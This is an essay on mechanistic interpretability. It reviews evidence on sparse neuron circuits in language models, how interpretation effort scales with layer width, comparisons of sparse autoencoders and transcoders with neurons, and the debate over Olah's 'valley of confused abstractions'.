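Even if every neuron in a layer responded to something a person could name, understanding the network would still require knowing which neurons produce each behaviour and how they affect one another. There would also have to be few enough neurons for a person to work through.

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, thought people could understand a large network if they were willing to inspect every neuron. Evan Hubinger (2019) reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable code, which might be as long as the Linux kernel. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Gabriel Goh, a member of the team, said that success would mean the readable version could replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. Most of the evidence since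 then concerns single behaviours, and explaining one behaviour is a much lower standard.

### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

Some of the best evidence that neurons are a good starting point comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. One task was subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" should continue with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. They found the circuit as follows:

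1. Run the model on both prompts and record how much each neuron's activation h changes.
2. Multiply this change by the gradient ∂m/∂h to estimate the neuron's contribution to the choice of verb.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest contributions and hold all the others at their average activations.

Gradients can be unreliable in deep networks, so Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps in the model as fixed multipliers when it calculates them. They then tested the circuit in the unmodified model:

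faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the rest unchanged. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. About 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, came close to both scores.

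Earlier studies had found that circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to an unfair comparison, because the earlier studies had used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, which are not neurons (nor are the entries of the residual stream). Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP eliminated the remaining difference in size.

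But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. The method selects neurons for their effect on the output, and a neuron with a clear role in choosing verbs can also respond to many unrelated things elsewhere. Arora and colleagues also didn't vary the model's width, so their result shows that neurons can be useful without widening, but it doesn't show that widening makes circuits easier to understand.

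They came closer to reading a circuit for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

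These experiments show that the chosen neurons affect the answer in the expected way, but not that these 23 neurons are enough to produce it. The explanation leaves out the other 234. Some neurons also don't fit their group's name well. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un".

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups the neurons in a circuit automatically and has a language model describe each group. This shortens the explanation, but it adds another step that could introduce errors.

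### How the work grows with width

In a transformer, a neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer, because all layers read from and add to the same residual stream. With L layers of m neurons, there are

Lm neurons and (L(L − 1)/2) × m² possible connections.

Doubling the width of every layer therefore doubles the number of neurons and quadruples the number of possible connections. The table shows this for Korznikov and colleagues' five-layer models, which use vectors of 256 numbers.

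| Neurons per layer | Neurons in all | Possible connections | MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5,120 | 10.5 million | 2.6 million |
| 2,048 | 10,240 | 41.9 million | 5.2 million |
| 8,192 | 40,960 | 671 million | 21 million |

The number of weights only doubles because every connection passes through the 256-number vector. Leaving aside attention and normalization, the direct effect of one neuron on another depends on how well the first neuron's value vector matches the second neuron's key. The connections are therefore not independent, and there may be a shorter way to describe them than listing each one.

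Describing neurons and their connections one at a time is impractical in a large model. At a minute each, one person could look at every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B in about four working years, but looking at the 102 billion possible connections between them would take about 850,000 working years.

Connections are also harder to read than neurons, because the neurons at both ends have to be readable. If a third of the neurons are readable and these are spread at random, only a ninth of the connections join two readable neurons. Raising the readable share to two-thirds would raise that figure to four-ninths. Widening the network therefore helps here only if it raises the share of readable neurons, not just their number.

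Most possible connections don't matter for any one behaviour, so the size of actual circuits is a better guide to the work involved. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 most influential neurons for subject-verb agreement, which gave about 500,000 candidate connections. To reach 80 percent faithfulness, they needed either about 100,000 of these or 10 percent of them, which would be about 50,000; the paper gives both figures. Either number is large for a simple rule of grammar, and far larger than in the sparse models described earlier, where some circuits had only a few dozen connections.

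Larger models also seem to need larger circuits. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the smallest circuits that kept at least 80 percent of performance on four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The number of components in a circuit rose with model size:

| Task | Correlation with model size |
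|---|---|
| Completing a range of years | 0.90 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 0.72 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.60 |

If they used all six Pythia models in that range, only the first correlation is statistically significant. The components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, so widening an MLP layer would not change the count. The largest model has 1,056 of these components and the smallest has 54, so a circuit could have more components in the largest model while taking up a smaller share of it.

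The same study gives a reason for optimism. Tigges and colleagues found that models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same procedure to identify an indirect object. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, others steer attention away from it, and others copy "Mary" to the end. This procedure remained stable during training even when individual heads changed roles. An explanation of it can stay short as the number of parts grows. But small models can do these tasks, and Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of procedures.

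### Putting the width in the tool

Instead of widening the network, researchers can leave it alone and train a wide, sparse model to describe it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a vector x from a few active features:

x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

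An SAE describes what a layer represents, while a transcoder imitates what the layer computes. Both are called dictionaries because each feature has its own vector that can be looked up. A dictionary can be far wider than the layer it describes. The network itself runs as before, so it doesn't lose performance as it would if it were forced to be sparse.

The disadvantage is that the features might not be the ones the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues could check this because their sparse model has readable neurons to compare with. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its layers, giving both the correct number of features (8,192) and of features active at once (8). For each neuron's value vector, they then found the most similar vector in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random vectors would score about 0.24,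 so both dictionaries found real structure, but neither recovered the neurons exactly, even with the correct size and sparsity, which nobody knows for an ordinary network.

Some common tests may also be too easy to pass. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions that leave some of their weights at random values. On a test that uses five features at a time to detect known concepts, the random versions scored only 3 to 8 percent lower. When the feature vectors could move slightly from their random starting points, the SAE preserved the model's predictions about as well as a fully trained one. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

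### Whether learned features are easier to read than neurons

In language models, learned features usually score higher on interpretability than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the size of this advantage depends on which activations are tested. They treated a neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate features, which makes sense for gated neurons, and used an automated test of how distinguishable a unit's activating examples are. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

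This may help to explain a null result in image models, where the Machine Interpretability Score tests only extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues compared layers' original units with those of two kinds of SAE and found no systematic difference in this score, despite the gain in one ResNet-50 layer. The comparison was also exploratory and covered only a few layers. However, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* gives some independent reason to expect less benefit in image models. It reports no meaningful relationship between how rarely a unit is active and how easily people can interpret it.

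Dictionaries have a clearer advantage with very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each. In 76 percent of cases, the text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero, although their activations could still separate the phrase from other text almost perfectly. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20 percent. This hints that having more neurons allows more specific ones, but the model also differs from the dense models in other ways.

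Many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 published transcoders for features whose input and output vectors were both close to those of a single neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" were a minority of the dictionary but typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. They also accounted for nearly all of the similarity between a transcoder and its MLP layer in how small changes in the input affect the output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the full transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone, while the remaining features scored 0.05.

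When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's most active neurons and trained a single linear map to correct the output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Someone who wants to know what drives the model's behaviour may therefore lose little by starting with the neurons, but a dictionary would be better for finding a detector of one particular phrase.

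### What happens as dictionaries get wider

Widening a dictionary, like widening a layer, raises the question of whether the added units are new and readable. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative outputs count separately. For each dictionary width, they trained two transcoders from different random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both.

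| Features in the transcoder | Features found in both runs | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% |

As the dictionary grew about 32 times wider, the number of stable features only slightly more than doubled, levelling off near the number of neurons. More than half of the stable features were neuron features at most widths.

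An unstable feature may still be meaningful, since two dictionaries could divide the same concept in different ways. Training may also cause some of the instability. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, many features that didn't match neurons had barely moved from their random starting values after 15,000 steps. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at neurons' directions instead, training reached the same loss faster and left fewer features dead.

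Wider dictionaries can also divide a general feature into narrower ones, as larger language models seem to do with neurons. Researchers call this feature splitting. Each narrow feature can be readable, but there are more of them, and the general concept may no longer have its own feature.

A related problem, absorption, makes features misleading. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words beginning with L and another for "lion". Because the lion feature can also carry the first-letter information, the L feature can stay off for that word, which reduces the number of active features. "Words beginning with L" then looks like a good explanation of the L feature but has an exception that only a test on "lion" would reveal. Shi and colleagues report that absorption gets worse with width in a standard set of benchmarks, except in Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger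 ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not see splitting or absorption in their transcoders by default, so neither seems inevitable.

The amount of reading can become enormous. Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million features on one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues estimated that roughly 12 million of these were live and the other two-thirds or so were dead. Reading the live ones at a minute each would take one person about 100 working years. Dictionaries also leave some of the network's activity unexplained, so circuits built from their features need extra units to account for it, and nobody can read those units. A circuit of neurons doesn't need them because the neurons are the network's own parts.

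### The valley of confused abstractions

Larger networks take more work to interpret, but Olah suggested that capability could also change how understandable each part is. Hubinger describes a curve in which very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient has a clear meaning. Somewhat more capable models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused approximations. Interpretability then rises as models learn clear concepts like those people use, and falls again beyond roughly human-level performance, as the concepts become unfamiliar.

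Hubinger thought that the final fall might disappear if AI systems helped people inspect the model. Olah called the post a pretty accurate description of his views at the time. In a later review, Daniel Filan objected that a network's concepts could be familiar but still hard to find. People can easily understand each other's concepts, for example, but neuroscientists can't read them off the wiring of a brain. Filan also didn't expect inspecting every neuron and weight to scale.

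In the forum discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah explained that the curve came from a talk in about 2017 and was only a vague intuition based on informal observations of image models. A digit classifier with no hidden layer was easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer was very hard, and larger networks got easier again. The main evidence for this rise in interpretability was that InceptionV1 seemed easier to interpret than AlexNet.

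Olah offered other explanations for this pattern. The small networks may have overfitted their easy datasets, which could make their features less meaningful, or the larger ones may have had less superposition. The pattern might also be limited to image models. Only the superposition explanation closely resembles the argument for width, and the networks also differed in depth, design and training data.

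Later studies of image models support parts of the curve. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks are usually less interpretable, which fits the rise. But *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found no newer model easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and more accurate models tend to score lower. One could see GoogLeNet as the peak, since its error rate on ImageNet was already close to a trained person's. However, low scores don't show that later models' concepts have become unfamiliar.

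Language models fit the curve less well. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted the valley because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are hard to interpret. One reply was that one-layer transformers could be on the easy side of the valley, with current models still inside it. That would reconcile the observations, but it also makes the curve hard to test, since any decline in interpretability could be the descent into the valley. Olah thought that language models were hard to interpret mainly because of superposition, since their features are usually rarer than those of image models.

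A commenter suggested measuring how much of a model's ability people can explain in total, instead of the share they can explain. People may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that it may widen with scale. The total that people can explain and the gap can grow together, just as a wider layer can have more readable neurons and more unreadable ones.
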